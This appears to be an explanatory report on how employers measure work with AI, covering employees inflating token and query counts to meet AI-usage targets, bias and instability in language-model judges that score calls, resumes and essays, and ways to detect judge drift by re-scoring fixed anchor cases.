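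Companies can easily measure how much their employees use AI by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that suppliers charge for. Meta had an internal leaderboard of the employees who used the most tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them left AI agents running for hours to increase their totals, and that the top user's tokens could have cost more than $1.4 million in 30 days. Meta has since shut the leaderboard down. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes similar behaviour, which people in the industry call "tokenmaxxing", at Microsoft and Salesforce.

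Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by how many tokens they used. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that employees used an internal tool to inflate their numbers. Officially, the numbers played no part in performance reviews, but one employee said that managers looked at them anyway. Like Kaarbøe and Olsen's teachers, staff who believe managers are looking have a reason to inflate their numbers even without a bonus.

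Running an agent on pointless tasks to climb a ranking is gaming, because the employer pays for the tokens and gets nothing for them. But these reports are based on a few employees' accounts and don't show how common the practice is. A high token count can also come from a large, useful project.

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to each send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many more employees tried the assistant after the rule came in. But an unusual number of them stopped at or just above 200, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. A repeated question isn't always padding, since the first answer may have been poor. The bunching at 200 is harder to explain innocently, because people's need for help with their work would not naturally stop at the company's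 threshold.

The company then revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100. Branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare those that had already changed with those that hadn't. The number of queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The number of useful queries hardly changed. If the 31% figure also held just before the change, the lower target removed most of the repeated or off-task queries.

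Monthly sales per salesperson also rose by 7%, which seems like a large gain from sending fewer pointless queries. For someone near the old target, a 30% cut is about 60 queries a month, which might save an hour or two, while 7% of a working month is about 11 hours. Other parts of the revised incentives may have helped, or the quota may have distracted salespeople beyond the time they spent meeting it. Even without the sales figure, this is the clearest case here of a countermeasure that reduced gaming with little downside.

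Amazon has kept its target for AI usage but changed what it tells engineers. *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) reported that the company was urging engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and business results. It is too early to tell whether this has changed what engineers do, and it may not change much if managers can still see usage totals.

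### Scripted empathy in call centres

There is little evidence on how call-centre workers respond to AI judges. *Dear Customer Service Centers, Please Stop It With the Scripted Empathy* (Lewis, 2016) includes workers' accounts of the kind of behaviour that a badly designed form could encourage, but these accounts date from years before language models scored calls.

One of the workers, Arthur, had done customer support for the cable company Comcast and for Apple. He said Comcast marked workers down if they did not say things in "a very specific way", and three marks in a month led to a meeting with the area manager and possibly to dismissal. At Apple, he had to assure customers early in the call that he would fix the problem and that he felt the way they did. He found that this often made them angrier. Another former Comcast worker, who writes as Redway Havens, thought the empathy script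 made the company appear to care when it didn't.

Comcast told Lewis that it gave staff suggested guides, not scripts, and Apple also denied scripting its calls. The recollections of two former employees aren't enough to establish whether the companies used scripts, or how often workers elsewhere recite phrases for the sake of a score.

If Arthur's account is right, a worker who recites the phrase to an irritated customer avoids a bad mark without helping anyone. That meets the definition of gaming if the company wants calmer customers. But the rule is at fault, because the company requires the phrase and could fire the worker for not saying it. If the company mainly wants every call to sound the same, as Kerr's insurance company apparently wanted good attendance, the worker is giving it what it wants and isn't gaming.

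Lewis's sources suggest training as a remedy. Bruce Temkin, a customer experience consultant, recommended teaching workers why empathy matters, giving them several examples, and letting them choose their own words. Lewis reports no trial of this approach.

An AI judge could make it easier to score calls this way, because it can recognise an apology in words that nobody listed in advance. Software that searches for fixed phrases can't, so it pushes workers towards the exact wording. But a judge that reads only a transcript may give "I understand how frustrating this is" full marks whether the worker sounded sincere or bored, and sounding bored takes less effort. An employer could find out which effect is stronger by comparing calls from before and after it introduced the judge, to see whether workers' wording became more uniform and whether customers had to call back less often.

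The same records could reveal call avoidance, in which a worker transfers or cuts off difficult callers to protect her average score. Even if a judge scores each of her remaining calls correctly, her average can be misleadingly high because other workers get the hardest problems. To detect this, the employer would need to check transfers and dropped calls as well as scores, and compare workers who receive a similar mix of problems.

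## When a score moves with something other than the work

An AI judge can give the wrong score even when nobody is gaming it. Suppose a judge passes Monica's call, then fails the same transcript after someone changes her name to "Dmitri". Either the judge responded to the name or its verdicts are partly random, and Monica has reason to complain in both cases.

Bias here means that a score depends on features that should not matter. Discrimination law protects some of these features, such as ethnicity and disability, but a score that depended on the weather would be biased too. Personnel psychologists would call this contamination. Whether a feature should matter depends on the question. Politeness should affect the answer to "was the worker polite?" but not to "did the worker resolve the issue?"

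### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test scores two versions of the same work that differ only in something that should not matter. If the judge answers yes or no, the usual result is the flip rate, the share of such pairs on which the verdict changes. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues take N transcripts and make a version of each for every value of a feature. Two genders give one pair of versions per transcript, and six ethnicities give 15. With P pairs per transcript,

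flip rate = (number of pairs whose verdicts differ) / (P × N)

For scores from 0 to 100, they average the size of the change, where s and s′ are the scores of the two versions in a pair:

mean score difference = (sum of |s − s′| over all pairs) / (P × N)

Neither formula records the direction of the change. Suppose that switching from a man's name to a woman's changes the verdict on 8 calls in 100. If four calls go from pass to fail and four go from fail to pass, the pass rate stays the same. If all eight go from pass to fail, it drops by 8 points. The flip rate is 8% in both cases. Over hundreds of calls, these errors largely cancel out in a worker's average only if they go in both directions about equally often. A test for discrimination therefore also needs to measure the net gap, which is the difference between the pass rates under the two names.

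The test also needs a baseline, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. Running the judge again on unchanged transcripts shows how many flips to expect by chance.

### Eighteen models on 3,000 customer calls

The main evidence on call scoring comes from a study that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues published in February 2026. They tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts from 12 industries. The right answer was yes for half the calls and no for the other half. They varied 13 features in three groups: the worker's identity, background information about the worker, customer or call, and the worker's style of speaking. Software rewrote or added lines in the transcript, or put background information in a header. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in the study, then rejected rewritten versions whose meaning had changed, and people checked the results.

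Across all features, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. The table gives averages over the 18 models for some features.

| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
| --- | --- |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |
| Ethnicity, through name and speech | 9.7% |
| Customer's status, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
| Religion, through name and speech | 9.2% |
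| Worker's past scores | 9.0% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Gender | 6.8% |
| Religion, through name only | 6.3% |
| Ethnicity, through name only | 6.0% |

Earlier coaching notes had by far the largest effect. A header might include a note that the worker had previously needed more empathy, or that she consistently exceeded expectations. Changing the header moved the score for areas to improve by an average of 25.6 points out of 100, while changing the list of past scores moved it by 14.9. A critical note after one bad call could therefore lower a worker's score on the next, which would then produce another critical note. The employer can prevent this by leaving old notes out of the scoring prompt. A manager who needs them to plan a coaching session can read them after the call is scored.

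Speech cues mattered more than names alone. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues think that safety training has taught models to ignore obvious signs of identity, such as names, while subtler biases remain. But some of the speech cues also changed the quality of the call. In one version of Monica's call, meant to make her sound like a white American, she greets the customer with "howdy folks" and calls the scam a "dime a dozen" story. A careful human evaluator might mark her down for saying that to someone who has just lost money, whatever her ethnicity. Claude rejected 16% of the versions with ethnic speech cues and 20% of those with religious ones, but it could have missed smaller differences in quality. So the 9.7% is probably too high as a measure of bias against ethnic groups.

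The researchers also measured how often the models changed their answers on unchanged transcripts.

| Model | Flips when a feature changed | Flips on an unchanged transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9% | 9.0% |

Most of DeepSeek-R1's flips could be chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku always gave the same answer to the same text, so its flips came from the edits. This doesn't establish that identity or style caused them, because a perfectly repeatable judge could still change its answer after any edit at all.

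An edit with no social meaning makes a better baseline. The study's second set of tests, which ran eight of the models on invented transcripts, included something close to this. Adding details such as the time of day, the weather and the state of the phone queue flipped 6.9% of verdicts. Changing the worker's gender flipped 6.4%, and changing only an ethnic name flipped 5.7%. In these tests, changing a name therefore had no more effect than adding irrelevant details. Verdicts shouldn't depend on either, but the result suggests that many of the name flips came from general instability rather than prejudice. An employer could reduce instability by scoring each call several times with small changes and taking the majority verdict, but that wouldn't help if the judge consistently favoured one group.

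The invented transcripts also reversed the ranking of some models. Claude Sonnet 4, the steadiest model on real calls, had an average flip rate of 9.8% on the invented ones, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell to 5.8%. An employer therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a fair judge and has to run the test on its own calls. Accuracy isn't a good guide either, since GPT-4o was more accurate than a low-effort version of GPT-5 mini (83% against 81%) but flipped more often (8.5% against 6.3%). Coaching notes had the largest effect on the invented calls too, at 12.3%.

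Telling the judge to be fair helped only modestly. When the researchers gave eight models a long instruction to disregard identity, background information and style, the change in flip rate ranged from a rise of 0.3 percentage points to a fall of 4.2. The instruction also told the judge to answer "No" whenever the transcript had no explicit evidence. That rule alone could reduce flips by turning doubtful cases into "No", which would make the judge harsher to everyone without making it fairer.

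The study comes from a vendor, Observe.AI, where one of the three researchers was an intern. The company can't release the real transcripts, so outsiders can't repeat the main test. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the figures for current ones could be better or worse.

### Resumes in the judge's own style

An applicant's choice of writing tool should not affect her score either. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether language models prefer their own writing. They used 2,245 real resumes that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every resume, based on the rest of the resume. Each model then picked the stronger of its own summary and the applicant's, without a job description. It saw only the two summaries because the work history, education and skills were the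 same in both versions.

The researchers measure self-preference as the share of pairs in which a model picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the other one, so a score of 82% means the model chose its own summary 91% of the time. In the latest version of the paper, five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored between 67% and 82% after the researchers adjusted for quality. Xu and colleagues reported a range of 68% to 92% in the conference version, published in October 2025. Smaller models had weaker preferences. Mistral 7B scored 28%, and the smallest Llama model showed no preference for its own writing.

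The adjustment for quality matters because a language model may write better summaries than many applicants. Xu and colleagues used regression to account for measurable features of the text, including its length, tone, use of pronouns and similarity to the rest of the resume. They also recruited 18 people online to each compare 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The three models in this part of the study, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, consistently chose their own summaries even when the human readers thought the applicant's summary was better.

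These checks make it unlikely that better writing explains the whole preference, but they don't show exactly how large the preference is. Word counts and tone measurements don't show whether a summary mentions the achievement a particular employer would care about. The human check was small, with three readers for each comparison. Those readers weren't choosing someone for a specific job, and nobody knows which summaries would have led to better hires.

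The evidence that models prefer their own writing to other models' is much weaker. After the adjustment for text features, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12% and to Llama's by 15.5%, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When the researchers used human judgments of quality instead, none of the three models clearly favoured itself over the others. Much of the apparent self-preference may therefore be a preference for AI-written text in general. For applicants, using some capable model may matter more than guessing which one the employer uses.

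Many applicants ask a chatbot to polish their own summary rather than write one from scratch, so Xu and colleagues also tested this. The preference for AI-edited text was generally weaker, but for some models it still exceeded 90%.

They also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four of ten resumes. The resumes came from five people, each with one version containing their own summary and one containing a summary the model wrote. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so writing style would matter less. The advantage would also shrink if nearly everyone used AI. Until then, a model with this preference will reward the kind of text that Galdin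 and Silbert found had stopped predicting good work.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was an instruction not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the resume. The second was a majority vote among the original judge and two small Llama models.

| Judge | Self-preference at first | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
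| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote more than halved the bias for all three judges, while the instruction did so only for Llama. But replacing the two small models with coin flips would also halve the bias. GPT-4o picks its own summary 91% of the time, and that choice would win the vote unless both coins went against it. Its summary would therefore win 0.91 × ¾ + 0.09 × ¼ = 70.5% of votes, a self-preference of 41%. The real vote reduced the bias by more than that, but an employer would still need to check that it picks good applicants and doesn't just add randomness.

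### Race, sex and disability in hiring

Economists have long run counterfactual tests on human employers by sending them invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models. They used about 6,000 real American job postings and 24,024 pairs of invented applicants. Each pair had one applicant with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

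GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave different verdicts in 1,396 of the pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. The verdict favored the white name in 953 of these pairs and the Black name in 443, so the net gap was 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. At that rate, if 5,000 Black and 5,000 white applicants with the same qualifications applied for a job, about 106 more white applicants than Black applicants would get an interview.

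Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results were weak enough that they could be due to chance, given the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models in that test favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap on either race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training first overcorrected the old bias and then brought the models closer to neutral, but they tested only one 2023 model and did not test the effect of training directly.

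A model that looks neutral in a simple test can become biased in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on real IT resumes with invented names. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in the simple version there was little bias. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

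Removing names did not eliminate the bias. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous resumes saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). This was enough to produce bias, although the colleges may also differ in prestige. The models' written explanations were neutral and didn't reveal the effect. A call-centre worker may likewise be unable to tell from an AI judge's rationale that her identity influenced her score.

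Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal calculations. A model converts text into long lists of numbers. The researchers found the patterns in those numbers that distinguish, for example, Black from white candidates, and set each candidate's value on those patterns to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every case, and usually to under 1 point. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by up to 3.7% for one family of models and by less than 0.5% for the others. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer could use it on an openly available model but not on one it can reach only through a supplier's service.

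Other studies find different biases or none. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites 2024 research in which language models screening resumes reproduced many of the race and gender disparities of older software. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews further tests. In one, with more than 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. In another, by Vohra and Ravikiran, none of 36 comparisons planned in advance showed a clear effect of names in hiring, lending and medical triage. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the names. A third test, by Tonneau and colleagues, used 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and even the direction of the bias depended on which cue signalled a person's group.

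Bias in favour of women also occurs outside English. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found it in five models that assessed Japanese resumes, and telling the models to disregard names and gender didn't remove it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared resumes that had a man's or a woman's name with a resume that had no name. One model gave an underqualified candidate lower scores when the resume had a name of either gender, and another gave a well-qualified candidate higher scores. Having a name can therefore affect a score, much as the weather did in the call-centre test.

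These results conflict, so they don't show that AI judges in general favour one race or sex. The direction of the preference depends on the model, the prompt and the cue, so a result from one system is weak evidence about another. An employer needs to test the exact set-up it uses, including the company description and any quota for interviews. It also shouldn't treat a preference as harmless when it favours a group that human employers have often disadvantaged, since an equally qualified person still loses an interview because of their name.

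The few results on disability point to a disadvantage for disabled candidates. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, compared candidates with the same qualifications, experience, race and gender. Models consistently favoured those who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer, as application forms allow. Employers often collect this information to monitor diversity, and they can withhold it from the judge. But *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that models can infer disability from other details, and that researchers have studied disability bias too little. It also reports that headscarves and background objects can change personality scores in video interviews.

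### Accents and the transcript

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues changed the text of calls that a speech recogniser had already transcribed, so their test can't detect a bias that enters earlier, when the recogniser makes more mistakes with some workers' accents than with others. In Monica's transcript, she tells the customer that the company "is soon unable able to cancel our refund". A judge that scores clarity can't distinguish between a garbled sentence that she spoke and a clear one that the recogniser garbled.

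Observe.AI's recogniser has an average error rate of 11.2%, but the rate could be much higher for some workers than for others. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compared several generations of speech recognisers and found lasting gaps between mainstream American English and minority varieties. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found that Indian and African accents were the hardest to transcribe. A newer version isn't always better for everyone. The large version of OpenAI's Whisper did worse on Indian accents than a small version because it added words nobody had said.

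Some evidence is more encouraging. The newest speech recognisers have a built-in language model, which might have made them replace unfamiliar speech with more standard phrases. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* found that the language model did not widen the gaps between ethnic groups. The best of these recognisers got 4.7% of words wrong on a test with diverse American speakers, while one older model got 32.2% wrong. The older model had the smallest relative gap between groups, but only because it did badly for everyone, with a 41.6% error rate for Black speakers. An employer therefore needs to check each group's error rate as well as the gap.

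*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested models that take in audio directly. Two transcribed speech in six accents with error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%, which the researchers considered comparable. But the voices were synthetic, and real calls have background noise, poor phone lines and people talking over each other.

Error rates also treat all words alike. If the recogniser drops an "um", the judge's verdict probably won't change, but if it turns "can't" into "can", a correct statement of company policy becomes a false promise. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of British accents and financial voice assistants, cites earlier work showing that the error rate does not fully explain how much meaning a language model loses. *Beyond WER* (2026) notes that second-language speakers use fillers more than twice as often as native speakers, and that Whisper correctly transcribes only 56%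 of disfluent words, which include fillers. These errors could help a worker if the recogniser leaves out her hesitations, or harm her if it replaces them with nonsense.

None of these studies measured how transcription errors affect a worker's quality score. An employer could find out by having someone correct the transcripts of a few hundred calls while listening to the recordings, then scoring both versions with the same judge. The recordings are needed because a person who reads only the faulty transcript may not notice what is missing. If the corrections raise scores mainly for workers with certain accents, the recogniser's errors are lowering those workers' scores.

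### Whether human raters are less biased

People are biased too, and there are good measurements of their bias in hiring. Gao and colleagues cite two large experiments with American employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that applicants with white names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

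Of the 13 newer language models Gao and colleagues tested, only one, a small Llama model, had a racial gap larger than 1.6 percentage points, and it favoured Black names. This suggests replacing human screeners with a current model could reduce racial bias at some companies. But percentage points can mislead when overall callback rates differ. In the 2004 experiment, only about 6.5% of applicants with Black names got a callback, so a few points made a large difference to their chances. The employers in both experiments were also making real decisions with their usual procedures, while the models answered a short prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that a model's bias can grow when the prompt becomes more realistic.

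Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't necessarily remove the AI's bias. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* cites evidence that biased recommendations alter human decisions. A recruiter who sees only the AI's shortlist also can't reconsider the people it left out.

No comparable evidence exists for call centres. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report no flip rates for human evaluators, so their study can't show whether 6% or 16% is worse than a supervisor's rate. A human evaluator who listens to the recording hears the worker's accent, whereas an AI judge that reads an accurate transcript doesn't, but the human can understand a sentence that the recogniser garbled. Supervisors often know a worker's history and may remember the last coaching session, so the bias from earlier notes could affect them too, and that history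 is harder to remove from a supervisor's memory than from a prompt.

An employer can run the comparison itself by dividing its evaluators at random into two groups and giving each group a different version of the same transcripts. In each group's set, half the transcripts show a woman's name and half a man's, and the other group's set has the names switched. Each evaluator sees only one version of a call because she would recognise the second. The human gap is the difference between the average scores for transcripts with women's names and those with men's. The employer can fairly compare it with the AI judge's gap on the same transcripts.

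## When the judge changes and the work does not

Suppose Monica's team averages 83 points out of 100 in September and 77 in October. The average can fall even when the work stays the same, for instance because the supplier has replaced the model behind the AI judge, but her manager will probably assume that the team got worse. Four explanations for the drop are worth considering.

| What changed | Example | How to check |
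| --- | --- | --- |
| The work | Workers rush their explanations | People compare September and October calls without seeing the dates |
| The mix of cases | A billing error brings in more disputes | Compare scores within each type of call |
| The employer's standard | Supervisors now expect workers to offer a refund | The same people re-score old calls |
| The judge | The supplier installs a new model version | The new version re-scores old calls |

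Only the last of these is judge drift, a change in scores that comes from the judge and not from the work. A simple formula helps to describe how one judge can differ from another:

score = a + b × quality + e

The number a sets the judge's severity. If a falls by 6, everyone loses 6 points. The number b sets how far apart the judge scores good and bad work. If b is close to zero, nearly everyone gets the same score. The last term, e, is re-run noise, which differs each time the same judge scores the same work. A new judge may also use different criteria for quality, which changes how it ranks people.

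### The same judge, run twice

Language models normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model always give the same answer to the same prompt, its answers may vary. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, kept the model version fixed and the temperature at zero and ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons of chatbot answers. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending partly on the test. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5%. Seven out of eight of Gemini's verdicts never changed, but on the rest, which were probably close calls, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

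This noise matters much less for an average than for a single verdict. Ayyagari found that no chatbot's overall win or loss against the reference answers reversed between runs, although some judges changed the ranking of chatbots that were nearly tied. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points per call, it adds about 2.2 points of uncertainty to an average of five calls, but 0.25 points to an average of 400.

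When an AI judge grades the same work again, its answers to yes-or-no rubric questions may change rarely and fairly predictably. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had a decision model called Jev answer one set of such questions five times. Only 2.9% of its verdicts changed, and in every case the model had put the probability of "met" between 40% and 60%. An employer could send answers in that range to a person. A language model in the same study was less consistent, giving the same grade twice on 71 of 82 items.

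Job applicants don't benefit from averaging, because each sends in one application. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 CVs seven times with identical prompts and compared each run's five best candidates for a job with the five best on average. A typical run with GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18% of the candidates who were in the average top five, or about one per list. The figure was 30% for GPT-6 Luna and 3% for Jev. Ties at the cutoff caused some of these differences.

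*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that scores moved by less than one point on average between runs, and that how much they moved depended mainly on which model did the scoring. When many candidates are nearly tied, a single point can decide who gets an interview. Averaging several runs before drawing up the shortlist would help.

### New versions, same work

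Replacing the model can change scores much more than re-running the same model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 2,377 student essays at least three times each, and fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting any data. The comparisons between model versions used 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000.

| Older version | Newer version | Change in average score |
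| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were too large to be chance, and they didn't all go in the same direction. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school had switched to the harsher version between grading two equally able year groups, the second group would have looked 133 points worse.

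Correlation with human marks was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for the far harsher Sonnet 4.6, so it would not have revealed the problem. Weighted kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but an employer can't tell from that drop whether scores went up or down, or by how much.

An update can also remove most of the differences between scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three openly available models on several hundred machine-learning research proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59% of the places in the top 30% went to different proposals, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. Its average score was higher, so a manager who looked only at averages might have mistaken the update for an improvement.

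The written explanations did not reveal the problem either. Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote reasons specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list faults, its lists distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Only the final number had become useless, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in those numbers.

The 59% overstates the effect of the update, because version 3.1 changed 38% of its own top selections when it was simply run again. In a separate comparison that allowed for this noise, the update added about 14 percentage points to the turnover in top selections. Replacing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 added 35 points. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on both.

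The largest shifts come from recent commercial models. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had different model versions review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 recommended accepting 10%. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Random variation between runs can't explain this, since running each model again on a sample of 24 papers changed the recommendation for between one and five of them.

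Stating the standard in the prompt didn't help. When Guo told both Claude versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 recommended 92% of the smaller sample and Opus 5.5 recommended 12%. The two versions agreed much more on how to rank papers, with a rank correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers.

Part of the drop came from the criticisms themselves. After Guo rewrote the reviews in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model judged that the paper's text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. A new judge may score the same work lower because it finds more real faults. A worker whose score fell for this reason would be facing a stricter standard, and her manager would be wrong to conclude that her work had declined.

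### From essays and papers to workers

In these experiments, models judged essays, research proposals and scientific papers. The results apply to workers' pay only if the supplier changes the model or prompt without adjusting the scores to compensate, and the rubric leaves the model some room for interpretation. Pay must also depend on comparing scores from different versions, or on whether scores meet a fixed threshold.

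The size of the shifts probably won't carry over. When Zhang and Yang repeated their test on 48 pieces of code, Mistral-Small 3.2 used a normal range of scores, though it was still much more lenient than version 3.1. Qwen's shift almost disappeared. Sunkavalli found that asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones could change a model's severity by more than half a standard deviation. Scores for whether the worker gave her name will probably shift less than scores for active listening, but none of these studies tested that.

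A little evidence comes from hiring. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave applications from Japanese graduates higher average scores for content, structure and language than GPT-5.2 did. A call centre would have to measure the difference on its own calls.

### Re-scoring old calls

An employer can separate judge drift from a change in the work by keeping a set of anchor cases, which are old pieces of work that it never alters. For a call centre, the procedure could be:

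1. Choose anchor calls of every common type, including good, bad and borderline ones, and keep their transcripts.
2. Have at least two people score them, and save their scores along with those of the current judge.
3. When the model or prompt changes, have the new judge score the same transcripts, preferably several times.
4. Subtract the old judge's score from the new one for each call. The calls are identical, so a consistent difference must come from the judge.
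5. Compare both judges with the human scores to see which is closer to the company's standard. If the standard itself may have moved, have people score some of the anchors again without seeing the old marks.

This doesn't need many anchors, because comparing two scores for the same item removes the differences between items. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays.

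In Monica's case, suppose a team needs an average of 80 for its bonus and the company updated its judge on 1 October. Simple enquiries were 70% of calls in September and 60% in October, and the rest were disputes. The company has 30 anchor calls of each type. The figures are invented.

| | Simple enquiries | Disputes | All calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September calls, old judge | 86 | 76 | 83 |
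| October calls, new judge | 83 | 68 | 77 |
| Anchors, human evaluators | 83 | 76 | |
| Anchors, old judge | 85 | 74 | |
| Anchors, new judge | 81 | 65 | |

On the anchors, the new judge gives 4 points less for simple enquiries and 9 less for disputes. The company can now divide up the team's 6-point drop:

- **Mix of calls:** with September's scores and October's mix, the average would have been 0.6 × 86 + 0.4 × 76 = 82, a loss of 1 point.
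- **Judge:** the update accounts for 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × (−9) = −6 points.
- **Everything else:** the remaining change is −6 + 1 + 6 = +1 point.

The old judge would have given October's calls about 83, so the team lost its bonus because of the update. If the differences on individual anchors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the judge's share is about 2.6 points. Even with that error, the team would have been above 80, but the 1-point gain is too small to be evidence that the work improved.

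The human scores also show that the update made the judge worse. The old judge was within 2 points of the evaluators on both types of call, while the new one is 11 points too harsh on disputes. If the evaluators had agreed with the new judge, the company might conclude that its earlier bonuses were too generous, but it would still have no evidence that the team's work had declined.

Anchors can't show what caused the rest of the change. If workers have learned phrases that raise the judge's scores, their new calls will score higher while the old ones stay the same, so gaming will look like better work. The anchors also have to resemble current cases. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, Zhang and Yang measured a shift of 0.45 standard deviations on their anchors but 0.73 on a broader set of proposals. If the old version of the judge is still available, it is safer to have it score a sample of October's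 calls as well.

### Watching for changes nobody announced

A supplier can change a model without telling its customers, so an employer may not know when to re-score the anchors. It could re-score a few every day, but each check gives an ordinary statistical test another chance to raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) simulated this kind of monitoring with a test that allows a 5% error rate at each check. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

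Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. Let y be the judge's new score for an anchor and h the human score, both between 0 and 1. The gap between them, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

and q is the average of g for the original judge. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each re-scored anchor by

1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, set using only earlier results. If the judge has become harsher, g tends to be below q and the stake grows. A second test with the sign reversed looks for leniency.

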